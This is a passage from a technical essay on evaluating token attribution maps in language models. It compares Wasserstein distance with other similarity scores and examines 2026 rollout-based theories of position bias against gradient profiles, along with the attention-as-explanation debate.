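Rollout without residual connections is close to this case in deep models. Herasimchyk and colleagues report a W1 of 0.65 for such a rollout of the language model BLOOM-176B. This value mostly reflects the mean position of the gradient profile, which is about 65% of the way through the text.

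W1 is also never smaller than the gap between the two mean positions. Moving a unit of influence by some distance changes the mean by at most that distance, so no plan can close the gap in means with less total movement. W1 equals the gap when all the moves go in the same direction. This is the case for A, whose mean position of 0.5125 is 0.1625 below R's, so its W1 is also 0.1625. B needs moves in both directions, so its W1 of 0.0325 is slightly larger than its gap in means of 0.0275.

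The equal case matters for theories of position. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about attention, that stronger residual connections never raise the cumulative rollout weight at any position. Influence then moves only towards the end of the text, so the W1 between the two rollouts equals the shift in their mean positions. Their propositions are about cumulative totals, so W1, which is computed from cumulative totals, is a natural way to test them.

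Two profiles can have the same mean position and still be far apart. A profile with half its influence on each end token of a five-token text has the same mean as one with all its influence on the middle token, but the W1 between them is 0.5. A researcher who compared only mean positions would not distinguish a U-shaped profile from a single peak in the middle.

### Scores that compare amounts but ignore distance

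B's victory over A doesn't actually depend on distance. Two other common scores compare amounts token by token and reach the same verdict. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

It gives the share of influence that is in the wrong place. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information is lost when p stands in for q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

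| Profile | W1 | Total variation | KL divergence (natural log) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1625 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0325 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.675 | 0.80 | infinite |
| F | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

All three scores order the four profiles in the same way. The effect of distance appears when 0.10 of influence is moved off R's first token. W1 is smaller when that influence goes to the neighbouring second token (0.025) than when it goes to the fifth (0.10). Total variation is 0.10 in both cases. KL divergence and Spearman's ρ both rate the longer move as the smaller error, with a KL divergence of 0.05 against 0.08 and a ρ of 0.82 against 0.32.

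Total variation is also an optimal transport distance, with a ground metric of 1 for every move regardless of length. The choice between total variation and W1 therefore depends on whether moving influence to a nearby token should count as a smaller difference than moving it to a distant one.

Histogram intersection ignores the distance between pixels, which is easy to overlook. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses it to preserve spatial structure when comparing image attribution maps with known correct ones, and notes that KL divergence does not explicitly account for such structure. But histogram intersection adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave the score unchanged. For normalised maps, the score equals 1 minus total variation.

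Another problem with KL divergence is that it is infinite for C, because C gives no influence to some tokens that have influence in R. Researchers usually add a small constant to avoid this, but the score then depends on the constant. C scores about 27.5 with a constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between 1 and the next larger double-precision number, and about 9.7 with a constant of one millionth. W1 stays finite without an added constant, which is useful for rollouts that put nearly all the influence on the first token.

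### Evidence from maps of where people look

The most thorough comparison of these scores comes from research on eye movements. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) studied eight scores for comparing a map that predicts where people will look in a picture with where they actually looked. They used 300 photographs, each seen by 39 people for two seconds. Only the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance, grew as the predicted locations got farther from the actual ones.

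One test used the map of a single viewer to predict where the other viewers looked. KL divergence was 6.19 for this map and 2.09 for a uniform map, so a real person's gaze seemed to be a much worse guide than no information at all. This happened because one person looks at only a few places, which leaves many zeros in the map. Earth mover's distance gave a far more sensible result, with 3.48 for the single viewer and 6.35 for the uniform map.

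Another test is less favourable. Bylinskii and colleagues started from the correct map, set a random selection of its important pixels to zero, and expressed the damage as a percentage of the difference between a perfect score and chance:

| Important pixels removed | Earth mover's distance | Pearson correlation | Histogram intersection | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 33% | 122% |
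| 50% | 3% | 30% | 61% | 270% |
| 75% | 17% | 50% | 82% | 391% |

Earth mover's distance barely changed when half of the important pixels were missing, because mass from the remaining ones had to move only a short distance to fill the gaps. A token map that left out every other important word in a passage could score equally well. That is a problem when the aim is to find which words matter, though not when it is only to find which passages do.

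Bylinskii and colleagues also found that earth mover's distance favours hedging. If people look at several places, a prediction that falls between them can beat one that gets some of them right. The effect is milder on a line. If a reference map has half its influence at each end of the text, a map with all its influence in the middle and a map with all of it at one end both have a W1 of 0.5. The tie is still odd, because the reference has half its influence at that end and none in the middle.

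They recommended Pearson correlation or a close relative of it for their benchmark, partly because earth mover's distance is slow to compute and hard to optimise. Speed isn't a problem for text, where the cumulative formula is fast. They also found that earth mover's distance ranked prediction models much as four of the other scores did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 among the five. One explanation they gave is that the models of the time tended to miss a place completely instead of being slightly off. If token attribution methods make the same kind of mistake, measuring distance will add little.

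The analogy between gaze maps and token attribution maps is also weakened by a difference in what they measure. An eye tracker has measurement error, and a person sees more than the exact point they are looking at, so a near miss in a gaze map may not be a miss. A gradient belongs to one particular token, so tolerance for near misses in text needs a separate justification.

### Near misses in image attributions and in phrases

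In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) studied tests of whether an attribution map stays stable when someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice. These tests usually compare the maps from before and after the change by top-k overlap or rank correlation. Kamath and colleagues argue that these scores penalise shifts of one or two pixels so heavily that random noise can look as harmful as a deliberate attack on the map.

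Their alternative counts a top-ranked pixel as matched if it lies within a small window around a top-ranked pixel of the other map. In a test with random noise on an ordinary image classifier, using the top 1,000 pixels, windows reaching three pixels in each direction raised the overlap from 0.26 to 0.71 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.79 for plain gradients.

Part of the rise is automatic, because widening the window can never lower the score. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, a common size for such classifiers, would have a plain overlap of 0.02 but a windowed overlap of about 0.62. Real maps cluster their top pixels, so their windowed overlap by chance is probably lower than 0.62. Still, the jump from 0.26 to 0.71 overstates how much of the disagreement was local.

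A survey by Kamath and colleagues supports the windowed score less than it first appears to. They showed participants an image with its original map and the map after a change, and report that 70% of responses agreed with the windowed score and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted a response as agreeing with top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. They counted a response for the windowed score if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the changed map.

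*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises the same stability tests for a different reason. The tests choose changed inputs with a method borrowed from research on attacks against predictions. Their results therefore partly reflect the model's robustness as well as the attribution method's, and a better way to compare maps would not fix this.

Kamath and colleagues also propose a rank correlation that allows for near misses by averaging each score with its neighbours before ranking. For the five-token profiles, averaging with one neighbour on each side raises B's Spearman correlation with R from 0.10 to 0.90 and lowers A's from 1.00 to 0.70. B is then closer to R than A is, as under W1. Researchers can therefore keep using ranks and still take account of position, although a three-token window is very wide for a five-token text.

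For text, the closest evidence comes from *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), which tested whether attribution methods that pick different tokens still pick the same phrases. The study applied six methods to a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and divided each input, about 24 tokens on average, into about 15 phrases. Agreement between methods averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale from 0.5, when two methods share no important tokens, to 1.

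They compared these figures with random baselines of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases and concluded that the methods agree more on phrases. This is doubtful because of another baseline in the same study, made by shuffling each method's own scores within the text. It rises from between 0.56 and 0.60 for tokens to between 0.64 and 0.69 for phrases. This increase of 0.08 or 0.09 is about the same as the increase in agreement, so phrases may simply be easier to agree on.

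Kamp and colleagues' analysis of noun phrases is more persuasive. Among 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships" in which the plain gradient picked out the noun, gradient times input picked out the determiner 899 times. The two methods seldom selected both words. Kamp and colleagues also found that punctuation filled roughly a tenth of the top four places for three of the methods, and they suggest that these methods may detect roughly where the important part of a sentence is without finding the exact token. If so, a token-by-token comparison would exaggerate the disagreement, while W1 would treat "the" and "ships" as only one position apart. They warn, though, that the difference between a noun and its modifier can matter a great deal in other tasks.

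### What W1 hides

The most serious loss is word-level detail, and it gets worse as texts get longer because every text is scaled to length 1. If a map gives all the influence to "cabinets" when it belongs to "key", its Wasserstein distance from the correct map is 0.75 in the five-token text "the key to the cabinets". In a 2,048-token text that contains the same phrase, the distance is only 0.0015, though the mistake about grammar is the same.

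W1 also barely penalises a prediction that flattens a narrow peak. Suppose a single token in the long text has 30% of the influence, and the prediction spreads that 30% evenly over the token and its 20 neighbours on each side. If the rest of the profile is correct, W1 is again 0.0015. A smooth curve can score very well against a reference with sharp spikes, even if a reader of the map would care about those spikes. Total variation would be about 0.29, so reporting it alongside W1 would reveal the error.

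W1 does not measure signs or overall strength either, because an influence profile contains neither. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) drops the signs before computing earth mover's distance, since transport requires non-negative amounts. Leaving the maps unnormalised can preserve differences in total strength. Bylinskii and colleagues give a formula that adds the difference between the totals, multiplied by the largest possible distance. But the raw scores must then be in the same units, and rollout weights and gradient norms are not.

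Researchers have addressed some of these gaps in benchmarks with a known correct answer. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid simple shapes in noisy images, so that they knew which pixels were informative, and measured the earth mover's distance from each attribution map to the shape. A model might use only part of the shape and still be right, and a faithful map would then miss the rest. Clark and colleagues therefore also report the share of total attribution that falls on the shape, which does not penalise omissions. To turn the earth mover's distance into a score, they subtract the scaled distance from 1, so higher is better, while the 2025 paper reports the scaled distance itself, so lower is better.

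### When token distance is the wrong ground metric

Measuring distance in tokens makes sense for corpus profiles, which mostly reflect position. A theory about the start, middle and end of long texts is about distance along the text, so a prediction that is off by ten tokens out of 2,048 is nearly right.

Two maps of the same text can have a small Wasserstein distance (W1) even when they support different interpretations. In "the film was not good", moving the influence from "not" to "good" shifts it by only one token, yet a map that highlights "good" suggests that the model may have missed the negation. The opposite can happen in a long document where a date appears near the beginning and again near the end. If the influence is on the first mention in the reference map and on the second in the predicted map, W1 is close to its maximum even though both maps identify the same fact.

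The transport formula works with any ground metric, so one option is to measure distance along the sentence's grammatical tree. In "the keys to the old wooden cabinet are", "keys" is six tokens from "are", but the tree links them directly as subject and verb. "Cabinet" is right next to "are" but three links away in the tree. The distance is still easy to compute with Peyré's version of the cumulative formula for trees. For each link, the formula takes the difference between the two profiles' total influence on the words below that link and multiplies it by the link's length, then adds up the results.

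A cruder option, which follows from the study of phrases, is to set the cost of a move to 0 within a phrase and 1 between phrases. The transport cost is then the total variation between the phrases' shares of influence. Confusing "the" with "ships" adds nothing to it, and neither does confusing "not" with "good" if the parser puts them in the same phrase.

Measuring distance in meaning would help with the repeated date. The ground metric could be the distance between a model's contextual vectors for the two tokens, which should be small for two mentions of the same fact. The cumulative shortcut no longer works with this metric, so the computer has to solve the full transport problem for each text. The researcher also has to choose a model and layer for the vectors, and different choices may give different scores. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they appear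 in similar sentences, so confusing "good" with "bad" might again add little to the Wasserstein distance.

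## The case for validating a prediction by its agreement with gradients

A high rank correlation or a low Wasserstein distance shows that two maps are alike, but not that either is right. The argument for still treating agreement as evidence is that two very different calculations would rarely reach the same answer by accident. If a mercury thermometer and an infrared sensor both read 38 degrees, the temperature is probably about 38 degrees, because faults in such different instruments are unlikely to produce the same wrong reading. Psychologists use this reasoning to check questionnaires and other tests, and call it convergent validity, a term from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.

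Rollout and gradients seem different enough for the argument to apply. Rollout multiplies attention matrices and leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention steps. A gradient calculation runs backwards from the model's output through the whole network, including those layers. If the two profiles still match, the natural explanation is that both reflect how influence spreads through the network.

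How strongly a match with the gradients supports a theory depends on how often a wrong theory would also match. Suppose a theory has a 25% chance of being right, and a right theory would match the gradients 80% of the time. If a wrong theory would match only 10% of the time, a match raises the theory's chance of being right to 73%. If a wrong theory would match 60% of the time, perhaps because the calculations of the prediction and the gradients share a flaw or because someone adjusted the theory until it fit, a match raises that chance only to 31%. The case is strongest when nobody tuned the prediction to the gradients and a plausible rival theory fails the same test.

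The best example comes from 2026 studies of position bias, a model's tendency to rely more on some positions in a text than others, regardless of the words there. Its best-known form is "lost in the middle", where models use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in between. Gradient profiles of trained models, averaged over many texts, are often U-shaped too, and these studies try to derive that shape from the structure of the network.

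### Why attention-only rollout collapses

The competing prediction that fails comes from Wu and colleagues, who proved that the share of rollout weight on the first token approaches 100% as layers are added, if residual connections are left out. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Every later token gives the first token some attention, because the softmax function that produces attention weights never gives an allowed token exactly zero. If this attention is always at least ε, each layer multiplies the share of weight outside the first token by at most 1 − ε. Wu and colleagues assume that the network's weight matrices stay within fixed bounds, so that the same ε applies at every depth.

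The guarantee is weak at realistic depths. In a text of 256 tokens, the last token's weights must sum to 1, so ε can't exceed 1/256, and 70 layers guarantee only that about a quarter of the weight has reached the first token. Actual rollouts collapse much faster because weight also moves back through the tokens in between. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the earlier tokens, each layer halves the average distance from the start, so ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth of the text's length.

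Trained models don't behave like this. Both later studies report that Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem, and both attribute it to the missing residual connections.

The U-shape could also come from the training data. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the right label in a sequence of eight items, and measured how accuracy depended on the answer's position. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training examples favoured answers at the first and last positions. When the answers were evenly spread, deeper networks favoured early items. A large model could likewise have learned its U-shape from texts that put important information at the beginning and end. Retrieval accuracy isn't the same as gradient influence, but anyone who derives the shape from architecture still has to rule out this explanation.

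### How the adaptive rollout works

Herasimchyk and colleagues keep the residual term and measure λ_t, attention's share of the signal, in each layer.

They also show that this rollout is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the last token and goes back through the layers. At layer t, the walk stays where it is with probability 1 − λ_t. Otherwise it takes an attention step, landing on the same or an earlier token with a probability given by the attention weights. The influence profile is the distribution of where the walk ends, and the sum of the λ_t is the expected number of attention steps.

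Setting λ_t to 1/2 in a 70-layer model reduces the expected number of steps from 70 to 35, which is still plenty to reach the start of a short text. With evenly spread attention, the mean position after T layers is (1 − λ/2)^T of the text's length. For 30 layers and λ = 1/2, this is 0.0002, so half-and-half mixing barely slows the collapse. For the mean to be 60% of the way through the text, λ would have to be about 0.03.

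Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this for infinitely deep networks, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues. The rollout collapses if and only if the sum of the λ_t grows without limit. A real model has finitely many layers, so its profile depends on how large the sum is and how far each attention step reaches.

The October 2026 version of the paper builds the attention matrix in two ways, depending on how the model represents position. Some models use ALiBi, which lowers the raw attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues ignore the words altogether and give each head h the weights

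W_ij ∝ exp(−m_h (i − j)) for j ≤ i

They then average over heads. The model's designers fix the slopes m_h before training, so nothing in this matrix is learned.

The other models use RoPE, which rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on position. RoPE has no separate position term to isolate, and removing the content would leave attention spread evenly. For these models, the method instead measures each token's contribution to the attention output on real texts. At each position, it subtracts one token's contribution at a time and records how much smaller the output vector becomes, counting an increase as zero. Dividing these reductions by their total gives the attention weights for that position.

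The next step is to measure λ_t. Let r be the signal on the residual branch of a layer and a the attention output that the layer adds to it. Then

λ = (‖r + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2‖r + a‖)

Herasimchyk and colleagues call this the norm-Shapley coefficient, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Here the joint result is the length of r + a. Attention contributes ‖a‖ if it is added first and ‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖ if it is added second. The formula averages these two contributions and divides by ‖r + a‖.

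For example, if r has length 4, a has length 3, and they are at right angles, r + a has length 5 and λ is 0.4. If a instead points directly opposite r, the sum has length 1 and λ is 0, because on this measure attention has only cancelled part of the residual signal.

Finally, they average λ_t and the attention matrices over a corpus, multiply the layers together and take the last row. Averaging before multiplying is an approximation, since the product of averages generally differs from the average of products. They compared the result with rollouts computed separately for each text, and the W1 distance between the two profiles never exceeded 0.0064.

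None of these steps uses a gradient. The calculation also doesn't guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token attention matrix that satisfies their monotonicity assumption but, in a continuous version of the rollout, produces a profile that peaks in the middle, at about (0.02, 0.84, 0.14). The theory could therefore have failed to match the trained models, which makes a match more informative.

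### How closely the prediction matches the gradients

The October version tests ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (1,000 prompts of educational web text), DCLM-Baseline (general web text) and Wikipedia. The main comparison uses texts of 256 tokens. The reference is the corpus gradient profile for the predicted token's probability.

The mean W1 from the gradient profile was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 for fixed mixing with λ = 1/2, and 0.09 for the adaptive rollout. A distance of 0.09 corresponds to moving attribution by about 24 tokens on average, and the other two distances correspond to more than 150. The adaptive rollout was closer than both in all 30 combinations of model and corpus, with distances from 0.02 to 0.19. The three methods rank in the same order when blank-out is the reference.

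Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the test with 2,048 tokens, on Wikipedia only. Here are the mean distances, with five models in each family:

| Text length and model family | Attention-only | Fixed mixing | Adaptive mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 tokens, ALiBi | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 256 tokens, RoPE | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 tokens, ALiBi | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 tokens, RoPE | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

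The 256-token results provide roughly the evidence required to argue for convergent validity. All three predictions use the same kind of calculation on the same networks, and the one with measured mixing matches the gradients far better. However, the other two, attention-only rollout and fixed mixing, count as closer to one failed alternative than two, because both put most of the influence near the first token and so make nearly the same prediction.

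The results for longer texts are less clear. For two ALiBi models, fixed mixing was almost as good as adaptive mixing. The distance was 0.15 with fixed mixing and 0.14 with adaptive mixing for BLOOM-7B1, and 0.18 and 0.16 for MPT-7B. These models have about 30 layers, so fixed mixing gives them about 16 attention steps, and ALiBi attention fades with distance. Wu and colleagues derived that the accumulated weight of a single ALiBi head peaks roughly t/(e^m − 1) tokens back after t attention steps, where m is the head's slope. With m = 0.1 and 16 steps, the peak is about 150 tokens back, which is more than half the length of a 256-token text but only 7% of a 2,048-token one.

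Fixed mixing probably does well here because the number of layers happens to suit the length of the text. Nobody measured its λ, and on Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens the same λ gives distances of 0.61 for BLOOM-7B1 and 0.62 for MPT-7B. A fairly low distance in one model at one length can be a coincidence. The deeper ALiBi models separate the methods better. Fixed mixing has a distance of 0.45 in MPT-30B and 0.49 in BLOOM-176B, compared with 0.07 and 0.16 for the adaptive rollout. The adaptive rollout's consistency across models and lengths is better evidence for it than any one of its scores.

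### A formula for an untrained network

If the architecture produces the U-shape, it should be present before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, March 2026) tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, using texts of 2,048 tokens.

Attention is simple in such a network. The vectors that determine attention have no systematic relation to one another yet, so each token attends about evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. RoPE makes no difference, because a random vector is just as random after a rotation. Chowdhury combines this even attention with a residual term, using one constant α for every layer in place of the measured λ_t. For long texts, with position x running from 0 to 1 and H layers, the profile is

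p(x) = (1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ_r C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

where r runs from 1 to H. The first term is a spike on the last token, for walks that never take an attention step. In the sum, r is the number of attention steps, C(H, r) counts the ways to choose the layers where they happen, and the logarithm describes where r evenly spread steps lead. It is flat for one step and increasingly steep towards the start of the text for more.

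Chowdhury also derives why the gradients should follow this curve. Changing an input token can affect a later one by changing the vector that attention passes along or by changing the attention weights. In a wide random network, the second effect is small, and the first has the same positional shape as the rollout. The experiment then tests whether the approximations are good enough, including the decision to leave out normalisation and the feed-forward layers. The two calculations are less independent here because, according to the derivation, one should follow from the other.

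The formula had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 with the measured profile. The measured profile was the gradient norm of the sum of all logits, which takes only one backward pass to compute. The correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than 0.99 suggests, because for any α between 0 and 1 the curve falls steadily from the first token to the second-last, so α can change only the rank of the last token. Removing the residual connection, and with it the spike at the end, would lower the correlation by only about 0.003. A rank correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that influence declines through the text, but it can't distinguish Chowdhury's theory from the attention-only theory it is supposed to correct.

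The Wasserstein distance could distinguish between values of α, because α strongly affects where the influence lies. With 24 layers, the mean position is (1 − α/2)^24, which is 0.54 for α = 0.05, 0.29 for α = 0.10 and 0.001 for α = 0.50. Near α = 0.10, changing α by 0.006 moves the mean by about 0.02, as much as the reported distance.

How Chowdhury set α therefore matters a great deal. In an appendix, Chowdhury calls it "the fitted parameter" and relates it to the size of the network's weight matrices, but the paper doesn't give its value or describe the fitting. If Chowdhury chose α to match the measured profile, that choice accounts for some of the agreement. The result would be much more impressive if α were calculated from the weights alone.

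Chowdhury doesn't state the ground metric either. If it is distance along a text whose length is scaled to 1, 0.02 means that attribution moves about 41 tokens on average. But a common software function for Wasserstein distance, when given only two lists of scores, compares the distributions of score values and ignores position. Without knowing which calculation produced the 0.02, a reader can't safely compare it with the 0.09 reported by Herasimchyk and colleagues.

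The U-shape at initialisation is still evidence against the view that training data alone creates it. Chowdhury compared gradient profiles of the untrained network with those of the trained Qwen2 model on 200 texts. Both had the U-shape, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points rose from about 100 in the untrained network to about 1,000 in the trained one. Training also changed the profile in ways the formula doesn't cover. High influence at the end spread from the last token to the final 10–15% of the text, and sharp spikes appeared where Chowdhury had joined excerpts from different documents. Herasimchyk and colleagues also point out that the formula gives a falling curve with a single spike at the end, instead of the broad U they find in trained models.

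### Whether the first study is circular

Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument is "partially circular". They attribute the U-shape to the architecture, but they measure λ_t in trained networks, so their prediction may already contain something the network learned.

The objection holds against the claim that architecture alone explains the shape. The ALiBi predictions take only λ_t from training, but λ_t determines how far influence moves towards the start, which is most of what the theory has to get right. The RoPE predictions depend even more on training, because their attention matrices come from running the trained model on real texts. These results can't show how the same networks would behave without training.

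The comparison with gradients is not necessarily circular. A quantity can come from a trained network and still be independent of the measurement it is supposed to predict. An engineer, for example, can measure the stiffness of a finished bridge and use it to predict how far the bridge will bend. Herasimchyk and colleagues state that neither gradients nor blank-out scores enter λ_t, and that they fitted no part of the rollout to the influence profiles. On this point their study may be stronger than that of Chowdhury, who avoids trained weights but may have fitted α to the profile being predicted.

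There is still an indirect way for the gradients to have affected the prediction, because the formula for λ changed between versions. The February 2026 version used

λ = ‖a‖ / (‖r‖ + ‖a‖)

which ignores the directions of the two signals. Both formulas can be written as

λ = 1/2 + (‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2D)

where D is ‖r‖ + ‖a‖ in the February version and ‖r + a‖ in the October version. The October D is never larger, so whenever the attention output is smaller than the residual signal, the October formula gives the same λ or a lower one. If r has length 10, a has length 1 and they are at right angles, λ falls from 0.09 to 0.05. With the same attention matrices, a lower λ moves the predicted influence towards the end of the text.

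The October version compares the two formulas on FineWeb-Edu texts of 256 tokens, again by W1 from the gradient profile:

| Model | Position method | Fixed mixing | February formula | October formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
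| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RoPE | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RoPE | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | RoPE | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3-3B | RoPE | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Mean | | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The change improves the mean from 0.24 to 0.10, and nearly all of the gain comes from the RoPE models, where the mean falls from 0.36 to 0.11. For the ALiBi models, the two formulas are about equally good on average, and the February formula is better for three of the five.

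Herasimchyk and colleagues justify the October formula on the grounds that it accounts for reinforcement and cancellation between the two signals, a reason that doesn't depend on gradients. They also cite its lower distance in its favour. If that result influenced their choice, they selected the prediction partly by its agreement with gradients, even though the gradients were not used to calculate it. Choosing between two formulas is a much milder problem than fitting a parameter freely, and even the February formula beats fixed mixing on all ten models.

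The finding that measured mixing prevents the collapse doesn't depend on which formula Herasimchyk and colleagues use, but the close match for RoPE models does. That match would be more convincing on models that weren't used to choose the formula. The researchers also use the October formula for one other prediction, about how the profile changes when they scale the attention output up or down.

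## The case against treating agreement as validation

Researchers have no token attribution map for a trained language model that is known to be correct, so they can't test other maps against it. Two maps that match may both be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. Agreement between two thermometers is more convincing, partly because anyone can test each of them in ice water, which has a known temperature. If two maps differ, at least one is wrong, assuming they estimate the same quantity, but the rank correlation or Wasserstein distance between them doesn't show which.

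The objection that agreement doesn't show correctness applies to Wasserstein distance as much as to rank correlation, because two identical wrong maps have a W1 of 0. It came out of a dispute about attention weights, in which researchers used weak rank correlations as evidence against one method before anyone had checked how well the accepted methods agreed with each other.

### The dispute over attention weights

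In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights can explain a prediction only if they correlate with other measures of importance and different weights would have led to a different prediction. They tested this on BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions. The network turns each token t into a vector h_t, gives it an attention weight α_t, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t.

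For each text, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two references. One was the gradient. The other was leave-one-out, which removes a token and records how far the output moves. They also tried a simpler averaging model, in which h_t depends only on token t. Here are the mean correlations for five of their tasks, with a range where the two classes differ:

| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model, attention and gradients |
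| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant tokens add noise to Kendall's tau. They argued that this noise should lower every correlation, yet gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the order of the smallest attention weights could be noisier than that of the smallest gradients.

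The averaging model scores higher because its attention weights are factors in the gradients they are compared with. Jain and Wallace treated the weights as constants when they computed gradients, so the gradient for token t in that model is α_t multiplied by the slope of h_t. In the BiLSTM, each token affects every h, so the gradient mixes all the weights together. The averaging model is therefore a useful yardstick. Its attention weights do scale each word's contribution, yet they only reach a tau of 0.48 to 0.84 across the tasks. A BiLSTM score of 0.40 looks less damning when compared with the averaging model's 0.69 instead of a perfect 1.

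"Attention is not Explanation" also tested changing a trained model's attention weights without changing anything else. In one film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but a very different set that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, criticized the later experiments, which swapped in different attention weights, but called the correlation results convincing. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights swapped in from outside don't belong to any model that someone could have trained. They also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, in which case finding another explanation proves little.

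"Attention is not not Explanation" includes a test that forced the network to spread its attention evenly. On the hockey and baseball posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.942 to 0.934. The network barely needed attention there, so its attention weights could explain little about its predictions. But this doesn't account for the low correlations in general, because spreading attention evenly also barely lowered F1 on a set of news articles where tau was higher, at about 0.4.

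Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately, in another test that didn't involve comparing maps. On the diabetes task, this model had an F1 score of 0.40 with even weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the BiLSTM's. The BiLSTM's weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that they are faithful to the BiLSTM.

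The dispute remained unsettled. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and concluded from experiments with people that attention still failed as an explanation. Their experiments measured trust and reliance, which can be low even for a faithful map. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal arguments against attention were incorrect, and proposed a way to isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output.

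### Accepted methods disagree too

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the methods used as a standard in Jain and Wallace's approach would pass the same test. They trained DistilBERT and BiLSTM models on five datasets, three times each, and explained 500 test examples per trained model. One method they used, DeepLIFT, compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the difference back to the tokens. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are versions of SHAP that build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively.

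These are some of the mean Kendall correlations for DistilBERT. The first two datasets contain film reviews, and the other three contain pairs of sentences or questions:

| Pair of methods | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
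| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Attention rollout agrees with DeepLIFT more than integrated gradients does on all five datasets, so anyone who rejects rollout for its low correlation would have to reject integrated gradients as well. The only pairs with moderate agreement are those in which one method builds on the other.

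On full film reviews, the BiLSTM's attributions from LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations of 0.59 to 0.73 with each other, while its attention had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.25 with them. The contrast that Jain and Wallace reported therefore holds for the kind of model they tested, at least on single texts, but it mostly disappears for DistilBERT.

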